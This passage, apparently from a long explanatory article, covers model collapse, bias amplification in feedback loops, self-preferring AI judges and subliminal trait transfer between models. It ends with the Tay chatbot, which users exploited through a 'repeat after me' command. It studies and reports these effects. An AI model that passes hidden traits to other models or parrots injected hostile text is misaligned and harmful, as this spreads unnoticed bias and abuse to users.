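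The centre of the curve also drifts, typically by about 8 cm over 100 rounds. Eventually the model gives almost the same height every time, and that height is probably wrong.

Extreme heights disappear long before this. The table shows what happens once the variance reaches 37%, assuming the centre has stayed at 170 cm.

| Distance from the average | Original share of people | Share in the model's output |
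|---|---|---|
| More than 10 cm | 1 in 3 | 1 in 10 |
| More than 20 cm | 1 in 22 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| More than 30 cm | 1 in 370 | About 1 in 1.4 million |

Individual facts can vanish even more abruptly. Suppose a text model repeats each claim as often as it occurs in the training data. In a sample of 100 sentences, a claim that makes up a tenth of the original text will almost certainly appear. One that makes up a hundredth has a 37% chance of being absent, and one that makes up a thousandth has a 90% chance. Once a claim is absent from a sample, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it can never come back.

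Bigger samples slow all of this down. With a million heights a round, the expected variance falls by only a millionth each time. A language model trains on trillions of words, so its common facts are safe from this kind of error. Its rare facts are less safe. Only a dozen pages mention the imaginary Tarrow pear, for example, so the model's sample for that pear is just those pages.

Sampling is only one source of error. A model may be too simple for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to heights with two separate peaks, or training may stop before it finds the best settings. Software that generates text is often set to favour likely words, which narrows its output. These errors tend to go in the same direction in every round, so a bigger sample does not average them out.

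### The experiments that made collapse famous

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for each short passage in the collection, and these continuations became the training data for the next generation.

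They tested each generation on real Wikipedia text using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The original model scored 115 before the extra training and 34 after it. When later generations saw no real text, their perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When a tenth of the original text was kept in the training data, it rose only slightly. In one example, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about church tower architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

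Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the model mixes up concepts and loses most of its variety. Early collapse is hard to notice because average scores can hold steady or rise while results for uncommon cases and minority groups get worse.

Sina Alemohammad and colleagues ran similar experiments with images in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024). MAD stands for "model autophagy disorder", a reference to mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle. They trained one model, StyleGAN2, on 70,000 photographs of faces. When each generation trained only on faces generated by the previous one, a faint cross-hatched pattern appeared on the skin and grew stronger up to the ninth generation. Keeping the original photographs in the training set only delayed the decline, but adding enough new photographs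 in each generation stopped it.

They also tried generating only the most typical, best-looking images, much as people do when choosing which pictures to post. The images stayed sharp for longer, but variety fell faster, which someone judging them one at a time would have missed. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic training data, cites a similar pattern in language models, whose text can stay fluent while becoming less accurate.

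These experiments show that collapse can happen and what it looks like, but they are a poor guide to how fast it would affect a large commercial model. OPT-125m was tiny even by 2024 standards, and in the runs with the worst results, each generation learned only from unselected model output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual remedy as keeping human writing in the training data. It also cites evidence that models are more fragile when their synthetic data comes from a few sources rather than many.

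### Replacing old data or adding to them

Developers usually keep at least some of their old data when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that keeping it changes what happens when models train on their own outputs.

The bell curve shows why. Suppose the developer keeps the 100 measured heights, adds 100 synthetic ones each round, and refits the curve to everything collected so far. In round k there are 100k heights, and the expected variance falls by a share of about 1/(100k²), which is 1% in the first round, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third. The declines shrink because each new batch is a smaller share of the data and the larger total makes each estimate more precise. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, or about 1.64, so the expected variance never falls by more than about 1.6% in total, however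 long the loop runs.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same pattern for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If each round replaces the data, the error on new cases grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If each round's data are added to the earlier data instead, the error never exceeds π²/6 times the error of the first round. They also trained small language models on short children's stories, and other models on faces and molecules. Results got worse each round when synthetic data replaced the old data, but not when the data accumulated.

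A larger OpenAI model had written the original children's stories. The language experiment therefore tested whether a loop drifts from its starting point, which is the right test for collapse, but it could not show that synthetic text is as good as human text.

Accumulation also has drawbacks. After 100 rounds, the developer of the height model is fitting a curve to 100 times as much data, of which only 1% came from measuring people. The first model's error also remains, so if the first 100 people happened to be tall, every later model will overestimate heights too. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), a follow-up from Alemohammad's group, distinguishes mitigating collapse, where later models level off at a worse standard than the first, from preventing it, where they never get worse than the first. According to the paper, earlier research had found no way to prevent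 collapse in a closed loop without outside knowledge, such as a check on which examples to keep. The paper presents its own training method for image generators as the first to do so.

### What counts as collapse?

Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four meanings in the literature: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and defects that grow from one generation to the next. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) later identified eight definitions, some of which conflict. A loop can therefore collapse in one sense but not another. For example, the bell curve fitted to its own samples loses its variety, but its error does not grow without limit because the centre stops moving once the curve has become very narrow.

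Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues use a stricter standard, counting it as collapse if synthetic data stop a model from improving as developers add data, even if the model never gets worse. Developers normally expect this improvement to follow fairly regular patterns called scaling laws. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), which summarises the group's *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), synthetic data can cause collapse even when they make up only 0.1% of the training data.

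A simple average shows how a small share of synthetic data can matter. Suppose a researcher is estimating an average from numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and one number in a thousand is synthetic and 10 units too high. This biases the estimate upward by 0.01, and collecting more numbers in the same proportions doesn't reduce the bias. Random error falls to 0.01 at 10,000 numbers, and after that more data barely help. The bias depends on how wrong the synthetic numbers are. If they were only 0.1 too high, it would be 0.0001, and random error would not fall to that level until the researcher had 100 million numbers.

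The stricter result therefore doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues. A model can stop improving without getting worse, and it may perform so well by then that no one notices it has stopped. *Strong Model Collapse* also found that making a model larger can worsen the effect, until the model is large enough to fit its training data exactly.

In an earlier paper, *A Tale of Tails* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues connected scaling laws to rare cases. Much of what a language model gains from more data is knowledge of increasingly rare things. If synthetic text omits everything below a certain frequency, the model eventually learns nothing new from more text of the same kind. *SynthSentry* notes that this omission removes rare cases instead of reducing everything equally, and argues that tests for synthetic data should therefore measure rare cases, not averages.

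### How fast real data correct the model

Hardt's stable signal gives another way to look at the loop. Let P be the probabilities a language model assigns to the next word, and P* the probabilities in real text. If a share λ of each round's training data comes from the latest model and the rest is new real text, then

P(next) − P* = λ × (P − P*)

The loop gain is the synthetic share. If 90% of the data is synthetic and the developer replaces all of it each round, 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the initial error remains after ten rounds. The error still disappears if the real share shrinks over time, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. Real shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove the whole error, but shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on leave some of it permanently.

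If the developer instead keeps all the text from every round, each round multiplies the error by 1 − r/N, where r is the amount of real text added and N is the size of the whole collection after the addition. As N grows, the same amount of real text reduces the error less. When a tenth of all additions are real, the error is roughly inversely proportional to the tenth root of the number of rounds. The tenth root of 1,000 is about 2, so halving the error takes around a thousand rounds.

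| Rounds | Error left if each round replaces all data (10% real) | Error left if everything stays (10% of additions real) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 66% |
| 1,000 | Practically none | 52% |

The last column assumes that the first collection was the same size as one round's additions. A bigger first collection would slow the correction further.

This differs from the advice to accumulate data because the two results concern different errors. Hardt's formulas assume unlimited data in each round, so they leave out sampling noise, which made the bell curve collapse. Keeping old data protects against new sampling errors, but it also preserves old mistakes that replacing the data would remove.

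Both effects appear if the height model's developer replaces the data each round but includes some new measurements. Suppose each round uses 10 newly measured people and 90 synthetic heights. The expected variance then settles at about 95% of the true value instead of falling towards zero, because the real measurements replace the variance lost to sampling in each round. A tenth of real data does nearly as well here as Hardt's theory predicts.

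Adding real text does less to preserve rare facts. If each round of training includes ten real sentences, a claim found in one of every thousand real sentences would turn up only about once in a hundred rounds, and a model that just counts sentences could lose it again soon after. Developers who want to keep such knowledge need enough real text about each rare subject, which a high overall percentage of real text does not guarantee.

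### Models that train on one another

The formulas so far describe one model training on its own output, but developers also train models on output from other companies' models. For example, Microsoft trained Orca on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies networks in which each model trains on its own real data plus output from any of the others.

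When several models train on one another's outputs, an error can pass from model to model and return to the one where it began. Each model multiplies the error by a factor that depends on how much synthetic data it uses, where those data come from and how sensitive its training is. Suppose model A multiplies an error by 1.5 and passes it to model B, which halves it and passes it back. Each full loop multiplies the error by 0.75, so the error shrinks even though A makes it bigger. If B multiplied it by 0.8 instead, each loop would multiply it by 1.2 and the error would grow.

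Wei and colleagues prove that a network returns to its resting point after a small disturbance if a measure combining all these factors and connections is below one. The measure can be below one only if every circuit shrinks errors, so a single circuit that doesn't is enough to lose the guarantee. Longer circuits are not inherently worse. If each step multiplies the error by the same factor, the average factor per round is the same for a circuit of two models as for one of twenty.

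Sharing data also makes models more alike. Several companies with different real data might each train a model on half real and half synthetic text, with the synthetic text coming equally from all their models. If every model fits its data perfectly, the variance between the models' average outputs falls to a quarter of the variance between the companies' real data. If the synthetic share is 90%, it falls to a hundredth. Models keep more of their differences when they form separate clusters that share little data with each other.

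Wei and colleagues tested the theory on four image generators, using 60,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles. In each round, every model generated 10,000 pictures and then trained on 10,000, some real and some synthetic. In all the networks they tried, quality fell as the synthetic share rose. In a second experiment, one model had all ten categories of picture and the other three had only two or three each. More synthetic data and denser connections generally made the models' outputs more similar.

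The experiment on real pictures was expensive, so the researchers ran each setting only once. Short circuits seemed to reduce the damage with real pictures but could speed it up in tests on artificial data. The general tendency for models to become more similar has stronger support, because the mathematics also predicts it. This matters to people who check one chatbot's answer against another's, because agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the chatbots have learned from each other.

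### How much of the web do machines write?

Web pages are a major source of training text, so the share written by AI roughly indicates how much synthetic data developers may collect unintentionally. The most thorough estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran detection software on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. They then corrected for the software's mistakes, using texts of known origin and pages from before 2022, when almost nobody used AI to write web pages.

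They estimate that 24% of pages with enough text to analyse contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 33% for pages only in English, 17% for pages with no English, 30% for .com addresses, and about 6% for American government and university addresses.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) give a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center report that found significant signs of AI in 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. They used the same archive and one of the same detectors, but did not correct for the detector's errors. Visokay and colleagues reasonably criticise this, since a detector that misses a lot of AI text will underestimate the share. It is less clear whether the correction explains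 a threefold gap. The two teams may also have differed in how they classified pages that a person wrote and AI edited.

These figures cover all pages in the archive, old and new. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied new English-language websites saved by the Internet Archive. About 35% of them were fully or partly AI-generated by mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

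The marketing agency Graphite measured the share of articles, such as news, blog posts and lists, that were written mainly by AI. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports a share of 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% in the second year. It has since stayed near 50% for more than a year, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). A third to a half is therefore a fair estimate for new text, depending on what one counts. Graphite's plateau is consistent with the continuing growth that Visokay and colleagues found, because the overall share rises as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones.

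Hardt's formula implies that errors would shrink quickly on the web as a whole. If 24% of a new model's data came from the previous model and the rest were independent, 24% of an error would remain after one round and about 1% after three. If half the data were synthetic, the error would still halve each round. The calculation is crude, because the AI text comes from many models and some of the human text repeats what chatbots told its authors.

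The average synthetic share can also hide subjects where the share is much higher. About four-fifths of the growth since 2021 came from sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. These sites may hold much of the web's writing on obscure subjects. If forty of the forty-one pages on the Tarrow pear repeat a chatbot's mistake, the synthetic share for that subject is 98%, and the mistake would take about 28 rounds to halve.

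### Has any deployed model collapsed?

No deployed frontier model is publicly known to have collapsed. The leading models have become more capable with each version, while the machine-written share of the web has risen from almost nothing to about a quarter. Developers have also deliberately used synthetic data to improve models. Microsoft's Phi-3 relied heavily on text from larger models and performed well for its size, and OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 learned from captions that another model had rewritten. In both cases the data came from a different model and added something the training set lacked, so neither was the kind of closed loop that leads to collapse.

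This is good evidence against late collapse, which any user would notice. It is weaker evidence against early collapse, because a model can lose rare knowledge while its scores on popular tests go up. Developers rarely publish how much synthetic text they use, so it is hard for outsiders to connect a gap in a model's knowledge to its training data.

A model can pick up a verbal habit or become repetitive without ever training on its own text, so a loss of variety does not prove model collapse. Robert Kirk and colleagues (2024) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning from human ratings, and found that this step alone made their answers considerably less varied. The same caution applies to ChatGPT's remarkably frequent mentions of goblins, which began in the spring of 2026 and which some commentators called a symptom of model collapse.

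## How does bias grow from one training round to the next?

Two of the four routes from output back to input are especially likely to make a bias grow. In one, the model's decisions determine which data people collect, and in the other, developers train the next model on labels or text that the current one produced.

### Patrols and the records they produce

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to suggest where to send officers. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this with an urn containing red balls for district A and black balls for district B, in proportion to the crimes on record. Each day they draw a ball at random, put it back, and send the only officer to the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, the researchers add another ball of the same colour. A district with more recorded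 crime is therefore patrolled more often, and only patrols can add to the record.

If both districts have the same crime rate, each should get half the patrols, but the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting records. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If it starts with 609 and 379 balls, the numbers of past incidents in two Oakland districts, the first district would keep about 62% of the patrols indefinitely, even if crime were no more common there. The old imbalance persists because the urn has no stable signal to correct it.

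If the crime rates differ, the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols. Suppose a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in district A and 20% of the time in district B, so B should get two-thirds of the patrols. Each district starts with 10 recorded crimes. When A's count has doubled to 20, B's has typically quadrupled to 40, which gives B the correct two-thirds. But B's share keeps growing. When A's count reaches 100, B's is about 1,000, and B gets 91% of the patrols.

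Ensign and colleagues also give an example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, in which every patrol again ends up in the second district. But that district would need about 300 billion recorded crimes before it got even 90% of the patrols. Over any realistic period, the starting records would matter far more than such a small difference in crime.

Police records also include crimes that residents report, and these reports don't depend on where officers go. If reports and discoveries count equally in the example with rates of 10% and 20%, B's share settles at 73%. The reports prevent the runaway, but B still gets more than its two-thirds.

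Ensign and colleagues correct the remaining error by discarding some of the crimes that patrols find. If officers spend 90% of their days in B, the software should discard 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in A. On any given day, the chance of adding a crime in B is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.8%, and the chance of adding one in A is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9%. These chances match the true ratio of two to one. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

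A police force could filter its data this way without changing the software. Ensign and colleagues tested the filter in simulations with the published algorithm of PredPol, which sold such software. The busier of two Oakland districts should have received 57% of the patrols. Its share varied wildly from run to run without the filter, which kept it around 57%, though still with a lot of noise. The filter assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is, so it may fail if they search harder in one district than in another.

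### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records. For a comparison that didn't rely on police data, they estimated drug use from a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched the city's residents. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

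This result shows only that a model can inherit a bias. To test whether the bias grows, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The algorithm then predicted a larger and larger gap between the targeted areas and the rest of the city. Since they chose the 20% themselves, the simulation shows how the loop works but not how strong it would be in a real city.

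PredPol told the news site Mic that it did not predict drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively (*(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). Lum answered this and other objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because health surveys offer an independent comparison, and their result about growth doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use. PredPol's choice probably weakens the loop, since victims report many car thefts themselves. But Lum points out that some communities report crime more readily than others, so these reports may also be biased.

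### Recommendations and hospital warnings

A music service has a similar problem if it learns only from the songs it recommends. Suppose someone wants to hear 70% jazz and 30% folk. If the service always recommends the most likely genre, it offers only jazz and soon has no recent evidence that this person likes folk. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, cite research in which recommenders built only for accuracy crowded out minority groups, who then used the platform less. One remedy they mention is to recommend each kind of item in proportion to a user's interests, which would keep some folk in this person's recommendations.

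Suggestions can also distort a different model. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of flu from people's searches and consistently predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac report that many people blame a change in Google's search suggestions, which began offering flu-related searches to people who did not have flu.

Hospitals can have the opposite problem, because an effective warning removes the evidence that it was needed. Suppose 100 patients have the same early signs, and without treatment 50 of them would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model warns the doctors, who treat all 100 and prevent 40 of the 50 cases. The records now show only 10 cases among the 100 patients. A model trained on these records estimates the risk at 10%, so the warnings stop, and 50 of the next 100 patients develop sepsis. Retraining on those patients brings the warnings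 back. If each round replaces all the data, the estimated risk keeps alternating between 10% and 50%.

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) studied how doctors who act on an imperfect model change the outcomes in its future data. Vaid and colleagues later simulated the process with data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. Retraining could improve the model at first and then make it worse, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*. Using one model can also make others less accurate. For example, sepsis often kills, so preventing it changes the data for any model that predicts death.

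Vaid recommends in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* that hospitals track the patients whom predictions affect. Developers could then leave those patients out of the training data. But if doctors act on every warning, the remaining patients will mostly be those predicted to be safe, and the next version of the model will have few dangerous cases to learn from.

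### When training on a model's labels stays bounded

The crimes, songs and illnesses in these loops are real, but a model can also label or write training data. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photo-tagging software. Some users accept its tags and post the tagged pictures online, and the developer later collects them to train the next version.

Suppose two-thirds of the photographs of female health workers show nurses and one-third show doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always picks the most likely label tags every woman as a nurse, so the next training set contains too many nurses. A model that picks labels at random in the same proportions as the photographs leaves the balance unchanged. The first model is right 67% of the time and the second only 56%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the model that makes the bias worse.

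Taori and Hashimoto turned this into a general limit. Let δ be the largest bias that training adds, measured as the gap between the share of nurses in a model's labels and the share in its training data. In each round, the developer adds m examples with human labels and k with the model's labels to everything collected so far. If δ does not rise as the data grow, the total bias never exceeds

δ × (m + k)/m

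however many rounds there are. This is the earlier formula for a mistake that recurs every round, b/(1 − gain), with δ as the bias added each time and the model-labelled share, k/(m + k), as the loop gain. If the model labels half of the new examples, the bias can reach at most 2δ. If it labels 80%, the limit is 5δ.

Bias barely grew in an experiment with small pictures, half of which showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of pictures that the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when it labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it labelled 50% of them. The model happened to reproduce the proportions in its data quite well, so δ was small.

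Taori and Hashimoto found a very different result with photographs of everyday activities. In activities such as cooking, where women made up 60% to 80% of the people in the data (about 70% overall), the first model labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, this figure rose to 97% when four-fifths of the new labels came from the model, and to 95% when half did. In activities with more men, the labels shifted towards men. Most of this bias appeared in the first model, before any feedback. The feedback loop then removed most of the remaining labels for the less common gender.

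The language model GPT-2 sometimes produced long runs of quotation marks, and how quickly this bias grew depended on how the software chose words. When it picked each word at random from the likely candidates, the average number of quotation marks per passage rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable passage, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the formula's limit. The formula's conditions may not hold for language models, so developers cannot treat it as a guarantee. Bias doesn't always move in a harmful direction, though. The search method produced less toxic text than the original data, and the share of toxic passages fell further over the rounds.

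### Gender bias in generated biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether generated text strengthens the link between gender and occupation. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion weights, on 27,752 human-written biographies divided evenly among 28 professions. The model then wrote its own biographies, which became the training data for the next round, for five rounds in all.

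The researchers compared two training regimes. In one, each round restarted from the model trained on human biographies, so earlier rounds could influence later ones only through the generated text. In the other, each round continued from the latest model, so earlier rounds also influenced later ones through the model's weights. Within each regime, the model either completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) or wrote new ones after seeing three real examples. As a control, they also trained a model repeatedly on the human biographies alone.

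To measure bias, the researchers showed each model real biographies it had not seen and made it choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. For each of the 28 professions, they compared how often the model was right about men and about women. They squared the differences, averaged them and took the square root, which gives large differences more weight. The gap was 10.3 percentage points before any training on biographies and 13.2 after training on human-written ones.

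| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Restarting, completed biographies | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restarting, new biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Continuing, completed biographies | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
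| Continuing, new biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |

The gap rose in the first round in all four runs with generated text, but not in the control. Restarting did not prevent this, so the text alone must have carried much of the bias. One run continued from the latest model and used completed biographies. In that run, the model was at first 9 points better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and 43 points better after five rounds. The gap in favour of male attorneys over female ones grew from 21 points to 49, but the gap in favour of female interior designers over male ones shrank from 30 points to 21.

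Proskurina and colleagues call this "fairness collapse" because the bias appeared before the model got noticeably worse in general. After one round of the same run, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had barely changed from 42%, but by the fifth round it had fallen to 32%. The control's score also fell, to 35%, so repeated training on a narrow set of biographies probably caused most of that loss.

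The last row of the table shows why a shrinking gap is not always an improvement. By the end of that run, the model's MMLU score was 25%, no better than guessing, and it chose the right profession 72% of the time instead of 80%. The gap may have narrowed because the model could no longer recognise professions well for anyone.

Other measures of bias did not all agree. In the run with the nurses, a score for gender stereotypes doubled from 0.51 to 1.02, but on a different test the model preferred stereotypical sentences slightly less often than before. The gap also jumped by several points from one round to the next, so small differences between the rows mean little. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that generated text can quickly add gender bias to a small model, but weak evidence about how far the bias would grow in a large one.

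### Political bias without model collapse

Keeping some real data can prevent model collapse, but it doesn't necessarily stop a bias from growing. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Each generation of the model then produced the articles used to train the next, and a separate program classified those articles by political leaning.

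The first model already produced 54% right-leaning articles from this balanced data. Without countermeasures, the share rose to 68% by the sixth generation and then levelled off. When a tenth of the real articles stayed in the training data, the share was 42% after ten generations, and the text stayed coherent. Keeping all earlier data worked about as well.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with articles from centrist outlets only. Keeping a tenth of the real articles again prevented model collapse, but the share of centrist output rose from 73% to 88%. They conclude that bias can grow even when collapse is under control. However, real data reduce a bias only if they don't share it, and all of the real articles in this run were centrist. The output therefore became more biased than the first model's while also moving closer to the original data.

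The software also chose the most likely word every time. Taori and Hashimoto's nurse example suggests that this makes a bias worse, so an experiment that sampled words in proportion to their probability might have found that the bias grew less.

The researchers also looked inside the network for separate causes of bias and collapse. Changes in 3,243 of the 9,216 neurons they examined were correlated with changes in bias, and changes in 1,033 were correlated with text quality, with 389 neurons in both groups. Two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 364 by chance. The small overlap fits the idea that bias and collapse have separate causes, but these correlations cannot show what any of the neurons do.

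### Models that judge their own output

In the self-improvement methods that Yang and colleagues survey, a model may also judge which of its outputs are good enough to train on. A bias in the judge can then grow over successive rounds, even if the model writes both good and bad answers. Suppose half of its answers are long and half are short, and the judge is 1.5 times as likely to keep a long one. If the next model reproduces the mix the judge kept, 60% of its answers are long. With the same judge, the share rises to 69% after two rounds and 88% after five. Adding fresh human answers in each round would limit this growth.

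Models used as judges may favour answers that resemble their own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own output over text from people or other models. A model can do this without recognising the text as its own, so removing the author's name from an answer may not prevent the bias.

A model's preference for its own answers is reasonable if they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this using tasks where the better answer could be verified. Much of the self-preference in capable models was justified. But when these models were wrong, they were more likely than weaker models to prefer their own answer. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this harmful self-preference. A strong judge may therefore introduce few errors, but those errors can be hard to remove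 because the judge keeps selecting them.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A developer can filter out biased text only if the bias is visible in it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that traits can pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any response that contains something other than numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names the cat as its favourite animal much more often than it did before training.

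Only a few of the numbers seem to matter. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises research that traced the effect to rare points where teachers with different traits would have chosen different numbers. Hiding those points during training mostly removed the effect. Shuffling the numbers or rewording the data can also destroy it, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).

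Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It depended on LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of adjustments to them. The effect weakened with too few or too many adjustments, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when these instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when the researchers left them out, compared with 9% for the original model.

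Researchers disagree about whether teacher and student must be closely related for a bias to pass between them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. A Qwen student whose OLMo teacher favored cats chose cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0% before training. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that transfer requires neither LoRA nor the same starting weights, size or design. The second paper used models that had not yet been trained to chat, which may explain some of the disagreement.

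A model can pass a trait to another model through scores as well as through text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model's trait sometimes passed to a student that learned only from its scores, but results varied across 48 combinations of students, judges, tasks and traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student could acquire a related preference more strongly than the teacher's own, so a test for the teacher's trait might miss what the student had learned.

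Transfer is most likely between closely related models, and developers who train a new version on an older version's output often use such models. But in most of these experiments, the teacher was given a strong, artificial preference and passed it on only once. They don't show that a weak bias would survive several rounds, let alone grow.

### Why average scores can miss a growing bias

A model can get better on average while its bias grows. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiment with dog pictures, accuracy improved by 1.6% in the run where the excess of dogs grew most. Accuracy improved because the training set became ten times larger, and the extra data helped with every kind of picture, which more than made up for the slight excess of dogs.

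Some scores improve because the test gets easier. Proskurina and colleagues measured perplexity, for which lower is better, on each round's own training data. In the run with the nurses, it fell from 16.1 to 10.6 because generated biographies are more predictable than human ones. Wang and colleagues also saw perplexity improve steadily, because the unprotected model's text became repetitive and therefore easy to predict. By the tenth generation, that text was largely incoherent.

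A large change in a small group can have little effect on average accuracy, even in a fair test. Only about 9% of the nurses in Proskurina and colleagues' test data were men. If a model became 40 percentage points worse at recognising male nurses and stayed the same for women, its accuracy for nurses would fall by less than 4 points. Its average accuracy across 28 equally weighted professions would fall by 0.13 points, too little for most developers to notice.

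## What goes wrong when users' reactions become the training signal?

Users reward answers that merely please them or look right, and a few users try to do damage. There is still good reason to train on their reactions, because a bias that barely changes an average score can be obvious to the people it affects, and they may complain about it.

### Tay and hostile users

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenage American girl, on Twitter and two messaging services. The company promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (Fortune, 2016). Users of the message board 4chan set out to make it say offensive things. Within 16 hours Tay had sent more than 95,000 tweets, many of them abusive, and Microsoft took it offline.

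There is little evidence that Tay learned racism from its users, though people often cite it as an example. Tay had a function that repeated whatever a user typed after the words "repeat after me". The Verge's report, preserved in the AI Incident Database, found that many of the nastiest tweets were copies of this kind, and repeating a sentence on command involves no learning. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) initially claimed that Tay had stored these sentences and reused them later, but retracted the claim after a search for examples found none. According to the blog's reconstruction, 4chan users provoked Tay for almost six hours with little effect before one of them found the command by accident.

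IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) takes the opposite view, that Tay absorbed some of the abuse and repeated it unprompted. It gives the example that Tay, when asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, called Adolf Hitler "the inventor of atheism". But that reply could also have come from the public data Microsoft trained Tay on before its release. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* points out that The Guardian had almost 100,000 tweets to choose from and offered only a couple of illogical replies like this one as signs of learning. Microsoft meant Tay to learn from conversation, but how much it learned in 16 hours remains unclear.

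Exploring Possibility Space also quotes an anonymous developer whose own chatbot turned racist a day or two after its release. The logs showed that this came from one particularly hateful user. The developer left the bot running, and over several months it learned from other people and made racist remarks less often, though it never quite stopped.

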